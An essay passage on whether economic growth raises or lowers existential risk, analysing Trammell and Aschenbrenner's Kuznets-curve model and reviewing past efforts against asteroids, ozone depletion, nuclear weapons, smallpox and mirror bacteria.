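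*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence, because it would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and threats of retaliation do not deter attackers who are willing to die. If ten equally serious dangers together created an existential risk of 20% per century, perfect defences against nine of them would still leave a risk of about 2%. That is roughly 200 times the 0.01% per century at which Thorstad found that reducing today's risk becomes extremely valuable.

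## Whether growing wealth would bring risk down

Rich societies can afford more defences against existential risk than poor ones. They may also be more willing to pay for them, because people who already live comfortably gain less from extra income and have more to lose by dying. Some economists therefore think growth could bring existential risk down again, even if growth raised it.

### From pollution to extinction

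The idea that growing wealth would bring risk down comes from research on pollution. A country that industrialises usually gets dirtier at first. Once its people are richer, they care more about clean air and can afford it, so pollution falls. A graph of pollution against income then looks like an upside-down U. Economists call this an environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar curve for inequality. The evidence for it is mixed. Sulphur dioxide and smoke did rise and then fall in many rich countries, though this took laws, and some of the dirtiest industries moved to poorer countries. Carbon dioxide emissions kept rising with income for much longer. A city that cleans up its smoke gets most of the benefit itself, whereas cutting carbon dioxide mostly benefits foreigners and later generations, and reducing existential risk is more like cutting carbon dioxide in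 this respect.

Aschenbrenner first applied the curve to existential risk in a 2020 paper, written before Trammell joined him. In his model, people divide their work and research between ordinary goods and safety. Consumption raises the hazard rate and safety goods lower it. As people get richer, a little more consumption matters less to them than staying alive, so they move effort into safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls, a pattern called the existential risk Kuznets curve. It would explain why the present is dangerous, because humanity is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it.

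Risk does not have to fall in this model. In one case in Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, consumption raises risk so much more strongly than safety goods lower it that no division of effort can avert catastrophe.

Some evidence suggests that richer people buy more safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), another version of Clancy's paper, notes that the economist Charles Jones reached a similar result in 2016, and that models of this kind fit the data on health spending. But people who buy health care mostly protect themselves and their families, and they may not pay as readily to protect everyone.

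### How the rebuilt model works

In the December 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner replaced this model with a simpler one. The level of technology, A, is the most people could consume if they spent nothing on safety. They scale consumption so that life is only just worth living at a level of 1. Technology grows at a steady rate, 2% a year in their illustration.

People keep a share x of this possible consumption, so they actually consume C = Ax. They give up the rest for safety. Some of this is spending, for example on detecting pandemics, and some is income that people lose when governments ban a risky way of producing things. The hazard rate is

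δ = δ̄A^α x^β

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the general level of danger. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard rate, and β measures how strongly sacrifices lower it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration uses α = 1 and β = 2. Doubling technology then doubles the hazard rate if x stays the same, and halving x cuts the hazard rate by three quarters.

The model assumes that β is greater than α. Replacing x with C/A turns the formula into δ = δ̄C^β/A^(β−α), or δ̄C²/A with the illustrative numbers. With those numbers, if technology doubles and consumption stays the same because the entire gain goes into safety, the hazard rate halves. If β were no greater than α, even putting the entire gain into safety would not reduce the risk, and a catastrophe would be certain unless consumption fell towards zero.

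An imaginary planner chooses x for the whole world at each moment. The planner wants people to be well off but discounts the future at 2% a year, so wellbeing a hundred years from now counts for only about 14% as much as wellbeing today. Someone with these preferences has little concern for the distant future. The wellbeing that people get from consumption is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ)

where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The next unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ). With γ at 1.5, doubling consumption makes the next unit worth about 65% less.

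### Why risk rises and then falls

If the planner gives up 1% of consumption C, wellbeing falls by C^(1−γ)/100. The hazard rate δ falls by about β%, which is worth βδv/100, where v is the discounted value of humanity's future. The planner should therefore make the sacrifice if βδv is greater than C^(1−γ).

When people are poor and technology is weak, consumption is precious and the hazard rate is low. The planner gives up nothing, and risk rises along with technology. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration this is still the case today, when the sacrifice would cost more than twice what it would gain. Eventually the two sides become equal, and from then on the planner keeps them equal:

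δ = C^(1−γ)/(βv)

If γ is greater than 1, the top of this fraction shrinks as consumption grows, and the value of the future, v, rises towards a ceiling. So the hazard rate falls, even though each new technology would have raised it if people had made no further sacrifices.

People would pay more for an extra year of life as they grew richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose their numbers so that a year of life today is worth about four times a year's consumption, close to an estimate for the United States. If consumption quadrupled, their formula would make a year of life worth ten times the new, higher annual consumption.

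Whether humanity can survive indefinitely depends on γ. The table keeps the other numbers from the illustration and changes only γ.

| γ | Hazard rate in the long run | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.5% a year | Zero |
| 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time | Zero |
| 1.1 | Falls at about 0.1% a year | Above zero |
| 1.5 | Falls at about 0.4% a year | Above zero |
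| 2 | Falls at about 0.7% a year | Above zero |

When γ is below 1, wellbeing grows without limit as people get richer, so the planner always accepts some danger for more consumption. The value of the future grows only at the same pace, so the hazard rate stops falling. When γ equals 1, risk falls like the earlier 1/n path, which is slightly too slow. When γ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit. At a γ of 1.5, for example, it can never exceed 2, and today's consumption already provides 1.33. The planner therefore gains less and less from further consumption, while a catastrophe would still destroy everything.

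Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from macroeconomics. Economists infer γ from choices people make at present incomes, such as how much to work or save. The model requires γ to stay above 1 for people far richer than anyone whose choices economists have studied, and nobody can check whether it would.

### How fast the danger passes

The simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In 2024, its 75th year, the hazard rate is about 0.1%, the figure from the Stern Review. It peaks at about 0.18% roughly 25 years later and then declines. From 2024, humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner picked some of the numbers to make the rise and fall easy to see, so neither the date of the peak nor the 65% is a forecast.

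In the simulation, the hazard rate declines by only 0.4% a year in the long run, so it takes over 170 years to halve. By my calculation, it returns to its 2024 level about a century after the peak. After about 1,800 years, it reaches 0.01% per *century*, the level at which Thorstad found that reducing today's risk becomes extremely valuable. More than 90% of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the peak, and nearly a third comes more than 275 years after 2024.

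This dangerous period is much longer than Ord's few centuries. Humanity still has good odds in the simulation because the risk starts at only about 10% per century and keeps falling after it peaks. If the hazard rate were twice as high throughout, the chance of indefinite survival would be about 42%.

Safety also becomes expensive. In the long run, the share of possible consumption that people keep falls by about 1.2% a year, so two centuries after the peak they would be giving up more than 90% of what they could consume. Technology would have grown so much that they would still be about four times as rich as at the peak, but it is hard to imagine any government keeping up sacrifices on that scale.

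Before the peak, by contrast, the planner makes no sacrifices. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that this is unappealing, but point out that changing the formula for small sacrifices would make some sacrifice worthwhile earlier without affecting the long-run result.

### Speeding up and slowing down

If the danger comes from the state of technology, faster growth reduces cumulative risk because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage. Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) quotes a magazine essay in which Aschenbrenner describes this as shrinking "the area under the risk curve".

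Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate the effect of technology suddenly leaping ten years ahead. Technology would be 22% more advanced, and the hazard rate would rise from 0.1% to about 0.12% a year, putting people alive at the time in more danger. But humanity would skip ten years of risk, which would lower cumulative risk by 0.011 and raise the chance of indefinite survival from 65% to about 65.7%.

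That is a small gain for ten years of progress. Cutting the hazard rate by about 8% for the next hundred years would improve the chance of survival as much. A lasting increase in growth can also help, because a planner who expects a better future has more reason to protect it now.

A complete halt to technological growth would eventually be fatal, because any constant hazard rate adds up without limit. In this model, growth that slows too much is also fatal. With the illustrative numbers, humanity can survive indefinitely only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time, which means growing by more than 0.5% a year after 1,000 years and more than 0.05% a year after 10,000.

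It is unclear whether anything can grow for that long. At a steady 2% a year, technology would be about 10⁸⁷ times its present level after 10,000 years, and it is unclear what that could mean. This problem matters less if the goal is only a long future. If growth stopped after 1,800 years, with the hazard rate at 0.01% per century and people still spending on safety, humanity would have an even chance of surviving nearly 700,000 more years.

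A forum post about the essay, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, asks whether we would still want to hurry towards the peak of the risk curve if humanity is near the bottom and the peak is very high. Suppose today's hazard rate is only 0.01% a year, but crossing the peak adds a cumulative hazard of 3, which leaves a 5% chance of survival. If people could stay at today's rate instead, they would have a 90% chance of surviving another thousand years, and their chance of survival would stay above 5% for about 30,000 years.

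So the objection works if stopping is possible and we don't insist on surviving forever. But it does not show that developing the dangerous technologies slowly is better than developing them quickly. If people are going to develop them anyway, going slower only exposes people to the danger for longer.

### When inventing is the dangerous part

The argument for speed is weaker for transition risk, which comes from developing a technology rather than from its continued existence. Jones's 2016 and 2024 models cover this kind of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the 2016 model "Russian roulette", because each step forward is like pulling the trigger once. In both models, the chance of catastrophe from a given step is the same however quickly people take it, and standing still carries no risk. The speed of growth therefore doesn't affect cumulative risk, which depends on how far people advance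 before they stop.

The answer again depends on γ. In a simple case, each doubling of technology carries a 7% chance of catastrophe, and people consume everything they can. They should stop advancing technology when a little more consumption is no longer worth the risk to what they already have. If γ is 1, they reach that point when consumption is about 22,000 times the level at which life is barely worth living. If γ is 1.5, they reach it at 36 times that level, and if γ is 2, at 11 times. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, people today consume about 9 times that level, so if γ is 2 they should accept only a little more growth.

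*AI acceleration*, from Faster, Please!, describes an exception in Jones's 2024 paper on AI. If AI could make people live longer, they might reasonably accept more risk, because extra years of life directly offset the years they might lose in a catastrophe, whereas extra consumption matters less the more they have.

To study intermediate cases, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly risk proportional to the speed of technological advance raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the time the advance takes, so the total risk stays the same, as in Jones's models. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk and doubles the total. If ζ is below 1, going faster lowers the total.

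Acceleration looks better when a planner responds to danger, because faster development leads to more spending on safety. Once this spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk even for some values of ζ above 1. But the model assumes that each safety effort protects against every experiment under way at the time. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does this, since it works equally well whether one laboratory or ten might have caused an outbreak, but safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy does not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overstates the benefit of this shared protection, and conclude only that faster growth could either raise or lower transition risk.

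In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which growth rate would minimise total risk. They argue that earlier studies made caution look better than it is by assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. According to a passage from the paper that appears in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, transition risk can limit how fast it is safe to grow, but if there is any state risk at all, the safest growth rate is above zero.

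A small calculation shows why. Let the state risk be s per year and the transition risk kg² per year, where g is the growth rate, so that doubling growth quadruples the transition risk. Crossing a dangerous stretch of technology of length L takes L/g years, and the cumulative risk is

(s + kg²) × L/g = L(s/g + kg)

State risk, s/g, becomes very large when growth is very slow, and transition risk, kg, becomes very large when growth is very fast. Their total is smallest when g = √(s/k). If the two risks are equal at 2% growth, 2% is the safest rate. If transition risk at 2% growth is a quarter of state risk, the safest rate is 4%, and if it is four times state risk, the safest rate is 1%.

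Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the safest growth rate "may easily be high". As long as growth is below that rate, people don't have to choose between getting richer and getting safer. Slowing down reduces long-run risk if growth is already above the safest rate, so 2PM's conclusion that it doesn't is true only below that rate. Nobody has measured s or k, so we can't tell whether the world's growth is above or below it.

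### Consumption or technology

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis. His main criticism, according to *Summary*, an overview of *High risk, low reward*, is that the 2020 model makes consumption the source of the danger. Consumption drives climate change, but an engineered pathogen would be dangerous because somebody knew how to make it, even if people consumed no more than before. If the worst risks come from knowledge, a model in which people become safer by consuming less gives no strong reason to expect those risks to fall.

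Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their new model avoids the problem. Its hazard rate rises directly with technology, and x covers every sacrifice made for safety, including paying for vaccines and disease monitoring and consuming fewer dangerous products.

This repairs the fault that Thorstad found, but the model still assumes that β is greater than α, so people can always buy enough safety to offset new dangers without becoming poorer. That may be true of pandemics, if better air filters and faster vaccines can keep up with easier genetic engineering, but it may be false of a weapon that no amount of spending can defend against. As we saw in the previous section, nobody knows whether defence will keep up with attack, and the model does not help us find out, because it assumes that a growing economy can afford enough safety.

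### Who the planner is

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their results depend on good policy, and no one is in charge of the whole world's safety. In one of their examples, policy does not respond to technology at all. The hazard rate is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x is set by policy, and x falls as 1/(1 + t)² whatever people invent. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2, and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology instead grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance is zero, because safety efforts do not speed up to match the faster growth in danger.

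Real policy is probably somewhere between this and the ideal planner. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the real effort, since it leaves out income lost to regulation and spending that also reduces smaller disasters. But actual spending still looks far below what would be sensible. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, reports Jones's calculation of how much it would be worth spending to reduce existential risk from AI. Even if we care only about people alive today, it would be worth at least 1% of GDP a year in some versions of his model, and over 8% in his main one. One per cent of world output in 2020 was about $850 billion, thousands of times Ord's figure.

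Jones's 8% also fits badly with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, in which the best amount to spend today is zero. That result comes partly from how their formula treats small sacrifices, which they admit is unrealistic. We therefore shouldn't use the simulation to argue that governments can wait until they are richer.

Suppose governments always acted as if humanity's future were worth a tenth of what the planner in the simulation thinks it is worth. They would start making sacrifices about 80 years later than the planner would, when the hazard rate had reached about 0.9% a year. I calculate that humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely would drop from 65% to roughly 10%. It would not drop to zero, because governments would still buy more safety as they got richer, and risk would still follow a Kuznets curve, though with a much higher peak.

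Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on this when they say that only a severe and lasting failure of policy could make slower growth safer. That failure would have to get worse as technology advanced, and there are reasons it might. Growiec and Prettner describe one in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). If people hand control to a very advanced AI system before they realise how dangerous continued growth is, they may lose the ability to change course. Leigh mentions a more ordinary problem, that governments can act only on the risk they perceive. If they underestimate the danger of each new technology by more than they did the last, greater wealth won't make them spend enough on safety.

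### Rivalry between rich states

The researcher Carl Shulman raised the more troubling objection that there is no global planner, and that states, however rich, spend money on dangerous things because they fear their rivals. A reader quoted this objection in November 2020 in a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), the forum post in which Aschenbrenner shared his first draft.

Pollution is a poor guide to whether growing wealth would reduce the risk from weapons. A rich country can get cleaner air by deciding to pay for it, but giving up a weapon may make it less safe if its rival keeps one. People who value their lives more highly as they get richer may want more weapons if they believe the weapons protect them, and a richer rival can afford more weapons too. The planner in the model doesn't face this problem because it decides for both sides.

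Competition between companies can have a similar effect. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that race to build AI with general, human-like abilities. If the market is small, a firm expects to gain by succeeding. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. A larger market therefore makes restraint harder, at least in this model, and economic growth tends to enlarge markets.

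Wealth may not make rivalry worse. Rich countries also have more to lose in a war, and in the same model, some policy changes, such as ways for firms to commit themselves to caution, could help. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect risk to fall because people will choose more safety as they get richer. If safety depends on what a rival does, both sides may want more of it and still not get it. Growth could then fund a larger arms race as easily as better protection.

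### Growth that moves everything forward together

The argument for faster growth also applies only if every technology that affects the risk speeds up together. If vaccines and the ability to engineer viruses both arrive ten years early, the world goes through the same stages but spends less time in each. If only the ability to engineer viruses arrives early, the world spends ten extra years exposed to engineered viruses without the vaccines to defend against them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speeding up vaccines while holding back dangerous research may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything.

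Faster economic growth is unlikely to advance every field equally. Leigh argues that companies have stronger reasons to develop powerful technologies, which they can sell, than safeguards, which mostly benefit other people. If so, extra growth could speed up dangerous technologies more than safeguards, a possibility the model does not cover.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn against reading their paper as a case against regulation. In their model, faster growth lowers risk partly because people sooner become rich enough to accept strict rules. They criticise attempts to slow technology in general, but still favour measures to reduce risk today if these target particular dangers and do little to slow progress elsewhere.

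## Global risks that have been reduced, and whether the reductions lasted

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model assumes that people can reduce a danger once they are willing to pay for it. The record of attempts is short, but it includes efforts to reduce the dangers from asteroids, ozone damage, nuclear weapons, smallpox and a kind of bacterium that nobody has made yet. Several of these dangers probably could not have killed everyone, so the attempts are better evidence of how people handle global threats than of existential risk itself.

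### Asteroids

An asteroid 1 km across could throw up enough dust to ruin harvests around the world, and one 10 km across could cause a mass extinction. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km within ten years. In September 2011 it reported that astronomers had found 911 of an estimated 981, or 93%, and that none of them threatened Earth in the next hundred years.

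In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an asteroid between 1 and 10 km across hitting the Earth in an average century at about 1 in 6,000. By the time he wrote, astronomers had found about 95% of these asteroids and ruled out a collision with them. The remaining risk came from the undiscovered 5%, so the chance for the next hundred years was about 1 in 120,000.

The estimate fell 20-fold because astronomers learned that the asteroids they found would not hit Earth this century, not because anyone moved one. Ord calls this an evidential change in risk, as opposed to a causal change, in which people reduce the danger itself.

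Before the surveys, there was also about a 1 in 6,300 chance that astronomers would find an asteroid on course to hit us within the century, which would have raised the estimated risk to nearly 100%. Averaged over both possible results, the expected risk after the search is still 1 in 6,000. The surveys turned out well, but that isn't evidence that people are good at reducing risk.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in February 2025. NASA estimated a 3.1% chance that 2024 YR4, an asteroid roughly 60 metres across, would hit the Earth in 2032. Within a week, further observations had lowered the estimate to 0.004%.

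Surveys can still lower the actual risk, because they give people time to deflect an asteroid. NASA tested deflection on 26 September 2022 by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one. The crash cut 33 minutes from Dimorphos's orbital period of 11 hours and 55 minutes. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds.

DART was an impressive test, but on a small asteroid. It changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres per second. An asteroid 1 km across has around 300 times the mass, so the same impact would change its speed by only about a hundredth of a millimetre per second. After ten years it would be roughly 10 km from where it would otherwise have been, which is tiny compared with the Earth's radius of 6,400 km. Deflecting an asteroid that could threaten civilisation would require much more powerful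 methods, much more warning, or both.

More powerful deflection methods could be misused. Ord points out that anyone who can push asteroids away from the Earth can also push them towards it, by accident while mining one or on purpose in a war. Sagan raised the same problem in *Pale Blue Dot*. Ord considers a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely, but thinks it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one. The natural risk from these asteroids is down to 1 in 120,000 per century, so even perfect deflection would do more harm than good if it created a higher risk of an equally bad artificial impact.

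I doubt the chance is so large at present. An attacker would have to find a suitable asteroid, steer it far more precisely than a defender needs to, and then wait years while astronomers watched it approach. But the chance could grow if mining companies start moving large asteroids routinely.

The low figure also covers only the next hundred years, so astronomers will have to keep updating their predictions. Comets from the outer solar system can arrive with little warning. If people stopped looking, the risk we should expect in a later century would rise back towards 1 in 6,000.

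### The ozone layer

People damaged the ozone layer and then reduced the danger they had created. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. On 16 September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that limits the production and use of CFCs and other chemicals that destroy ozone. Every country has since ratified it. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, said that countries had phased out 99.5% of these chemicals.

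The atmosphere recovers much more slowly, because CFCs stay in it for decades. According to the World Meteorological Organization's bulletin *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the amount of ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole. The last full scientific assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continue. The next full assessment, due at the end of 2026 according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), may change these dates.

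The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the size of the 2026 hole mainly to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which trapped cold air. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, said the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000 (quoted in The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

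In a 2009 simulation, Newman and other scientists estimated that without the treaty, and with production growing by 3% a year, about two thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. That would have been terrible for health and probably for farming, although nobody has shown that it would have led to extinction.

People also had time to act because the compounds industry developed, CFCs, contain chlorine rather than bromine. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone, pointed out that bromine destroys far more ozone than chlorine does, atom for atom. He thought that if industry had happened to develop bromine compounds instead, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before scientists could have explained it.

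Agreement was easier than it is for most global risks:

- A few dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter.
- Companies could develop substitutes at a reasonable cost, and the largest producers were well placed to sell them.
- Rich countries expected to gain more from fewer skin cancers than they would lose by giving up CFCs, even if others did less.
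- Giving up CFCs did not leave any country open to attack.

The treaty also added incentives. It restricts trade with countries that have not joined, and a fund helps poorer countries comply. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, about $230 million a year. Nearly half of the total was left over from earlier.

The main threats to this success are cheating and exemptions. The treaty survived one case of cheating only because scientists were measuring the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities acted.

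Governments exempted chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products because they assumed that production would decline and that only 0.5% of the amount produced would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that both assumptions were wrong. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports that use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% now leaks. At current rates, this could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. The study must be measuring recovery differently from the 2022 assessment, which expects those regions to recover by 2040. This is a delay rather than a reversal, because governments can still close the exemption.

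Monitoring is a bigger worry. In September 2026, the WMO warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery was disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). Two months later, governments discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them.

### Nuclear weapons

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell by about 83%, from more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,187 at the start of 2026. American and Soviet leaders began agreeing to scrap missiles in 1987, and the end of the Cold War then removed much of the reason for such large arsenals. Some of the reduction would be slow to undo. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it as fuel for American power stations.

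The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but the number available for use is rising. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), who track arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, estimate that about 9,745 of the 12,187 warheads are in military stockpiles. The rest are retired and waiting to be dismantled. L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that the total fell by 144 during 2025, while the number available for use rose by 141. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), this was the ninth annual rise in a row. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armaments, expects countries to start adding new warheads faster than the United States and Russia dismantle old ones, which would make the total rise too.

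New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons* notes that both countries had committed to staying within its limits until 2026. The treaty expired in February 2026, and *Nuclear Arsenal of the United States* lists no replacement.

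Without a treaty, the number of deployed weapons could rise quickly, though this is not inevitable. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the United States has about 1,700 deployed warheads and another 1,930 in reserve. It could load some of the reserve onto existing launchers or reactivate empty ones, and Russia could put more warheads on each missile. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia has about 4,400 warheads, only slightly more than a year earlier. Five years ago, the Pentagon predicted a large increase in Russia's shorter-range weapons, which has not happened so far.

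It is harder to say how much the fall from 70,000 warheads reduced existential risk. Fewer warheads mainly make a nuclear war less destructive, and perhaps not by much. The worst long-term effect would probably be nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. A 2022 study in *Nature Food* simulated a war with 4,400 warheads and estimated that more than five billion people could starve. Countries still have over twice that many usable warheads. If most of the damage comes from burning cities, many of the extra weapons of the 1980s would have added little to it, because they would have hit places that other weapons had already destroyed.

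Other scientists think much less smoke would rise high enough to have this effect. Even five billion deaths would leave billions of survivors, and Ord notes that scientists know of no way a war with present arsenals could cause human extinction. He worries this could change if the arsenals grow a lot. No one has shown that the arsenals of 1986 could have caused extinction either, so we don't know whether the reduction crossed any important threshold.

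The chance of war depends on more than the number of warheads. The Cuban Missile Crisis happened when the world had fewer than half as many warheads as in 1986. About 2,100 are on high alert today, ready for use at short notice, which leaves leaders little time to recognise a false alarm. Small arsenals can add to the danger if a country thinks it could destroy its rival's weapons in a first strike. The reduction in warheads almost certainly lowered the number of people a full-scale war could kill, but it is much weaker evidence that existential risk fell.

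### Smallpox

Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its vaccination campaign in 1967, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and in May 1980 the WHO's member states declared the disease eradicated. The risk of natural infection fell to practically zero, a larger proportional drop than in any of the other cases.

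Smallpox was unusually well suited to eradication. The virus lived only in humans, so animals could not reinfect people. Nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, which let health workers find outbreaks and vaccinate the people nearby. The vaccine was cheap, stayed effective in hot weather and gave long protection. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign despite their rivalry.

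Eradication ended the natural spread of smallpox, but the virus still exists. In 1978, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a laboratory. The Soviet government, which had proposed the eradication campaign, secretly produced the virus as a weapon. Officially, only two laboratories still keep samples, one in the United States and one in Russia. In 2014, however, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on an American government campus.

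Destroying every remaining vial of smallpox virus would no longer rule out the disease's return. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in the 1990s, and in 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had reconstructed horsepox, a related virus, from manufactured DNA. The work reportedly cost about $100,000 and took considerable skill. Few people could repeat it, but governments can't make everyone forget that it is possible. Bostrom makes this point by comparing inventions to balls that can be drawn from an urn but not put back.

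Eradicating smallpox has also made people more vulnerable to it, because countries stopped routine vaccination and most people alive today have no immunity. An outbreak is far less likely than it was in 1967, but the virus could now spread more easily if one began. Vaccine stockpiles offset some of this danger, as long as governments maintain them and can distribute them quickly. Even so, smallpox was never likely to cause extinction. It typically killed about three in ten of the people it infected, and societies survived it for many centuries.

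### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody can make one yet, but some scientists had been working towards it, partly out of curiosity and partly because mirror molecules could make useful drugs that the body breaks down slowly.

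In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, warning against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape much of the immune defence of humans, other animals and plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them either. If they found enough food they could use, they might spread through the environment with little to stop them. Adamala had worked on mirror cells herself but stopped. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria or fund attempts to do so unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. They thought the technology was at least ten years away.

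At meetings in 2025, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June, scientists broadly agreed that nobody should make mirror bacteria. This agreement is a norm among scientists, with no penalty for breaking it. They found it harder to agree on which steps towards mirror bacteria should also be off limits. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery cells use to build proteins, would help chemists make drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Some scientists wanted to restrict such work, while others thought restrictions would block useful research because of a distant danger.

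This is the reverse of what happened with asteroids. Hardly anyone counted mirror bacteria among the dangers to humanity before the warning, so the discovery should have raised our estimate of existential risk. But the scientists' response probably lowered the actual risk at the same time. Anyone who followed only the published estimates could have thought that the risk was rising when it was probably falling.

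Stopping early required little sacrifice because no company was selling mirror bacteria, no army had them, and chemists can make many mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. But restraint has to last as long as the danger does. Making a mirror cell will presumably get easier as biology advances, and the restraint could fail if a single laboratory ignored the norm. The agreement has given people time to find defences or stronger rules, but we can't yet tell whether they will use it.

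### Comparing the cases

| Case | What fell | By how much | Main cause | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Estimated chance of a 1–10 km impact within 100 years | 20-fold | Astronomers found that most were harmless | An end to surveys, or misuse of deflection |
| Ozone | Production and use of the controlled chemicals | 99.5% | A treaty and affordable substitutes | Cheating, exemptions and poor monitoring |
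| Nuclear weapons | Number of warheads | About 83% | Treaties and the end of the Cold War | New warheads and redeployed reserves |
| Smallpox | Natural cases | 100% | Vaccination | A laboratory escape or a deliberate release |
| Mirror bacteria | Chance that someone makes them | Unknown | Voluntary restraint | One laboratory that breaks the norm |

These cases show that people can act together against a global danger. They acted to protect the ozone layer while the science was still uncertain, and they acted on mirror bacteria before any existed. Rival superpowers helped to eradicate smallpox and later dismantled tens of thousands of their own nuclear weapons.

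We picked these cases because most of them are successes. A fair sample would also include the response to Covid and carbon dioxide emissions, which the world has not brought down after more than thirty years of climate treaties. Ord had expected people to unite against a clear and immediate danger like Covid, but he found that the unity lasted only a few months before old divisions returned. He also mentions a hypothesis that health agencies had lost their skill at handling such crises because they had gone decades without needing it. If so, success in reducing a risk can leave people less able to handle it later.

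The reductions are also small compared with what the time of perils hypothesis requires. On Thorstad's account, total existential risk has to fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000. The 99.5% cut in ozone-destroying chemicals is a 200-fold reduction, and it addressed only one danger, which probably wasn't existential. The asteroid surveys lowered the estimated risk by less than 1 in 6,000 per century, which is less than a thousandth of Ord's total of 1 in 6.

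None of these reductions has lasted long, either. Smallpox has stayed eradicated for 46 years. By the 10% standard we applied earlier to human extinction, this shows only that the yearly chance of the disease returning is probably below about 1 in 20. The number of nuclear weapons began to fall about 40 years ago, and that decline has partly started to reverse.

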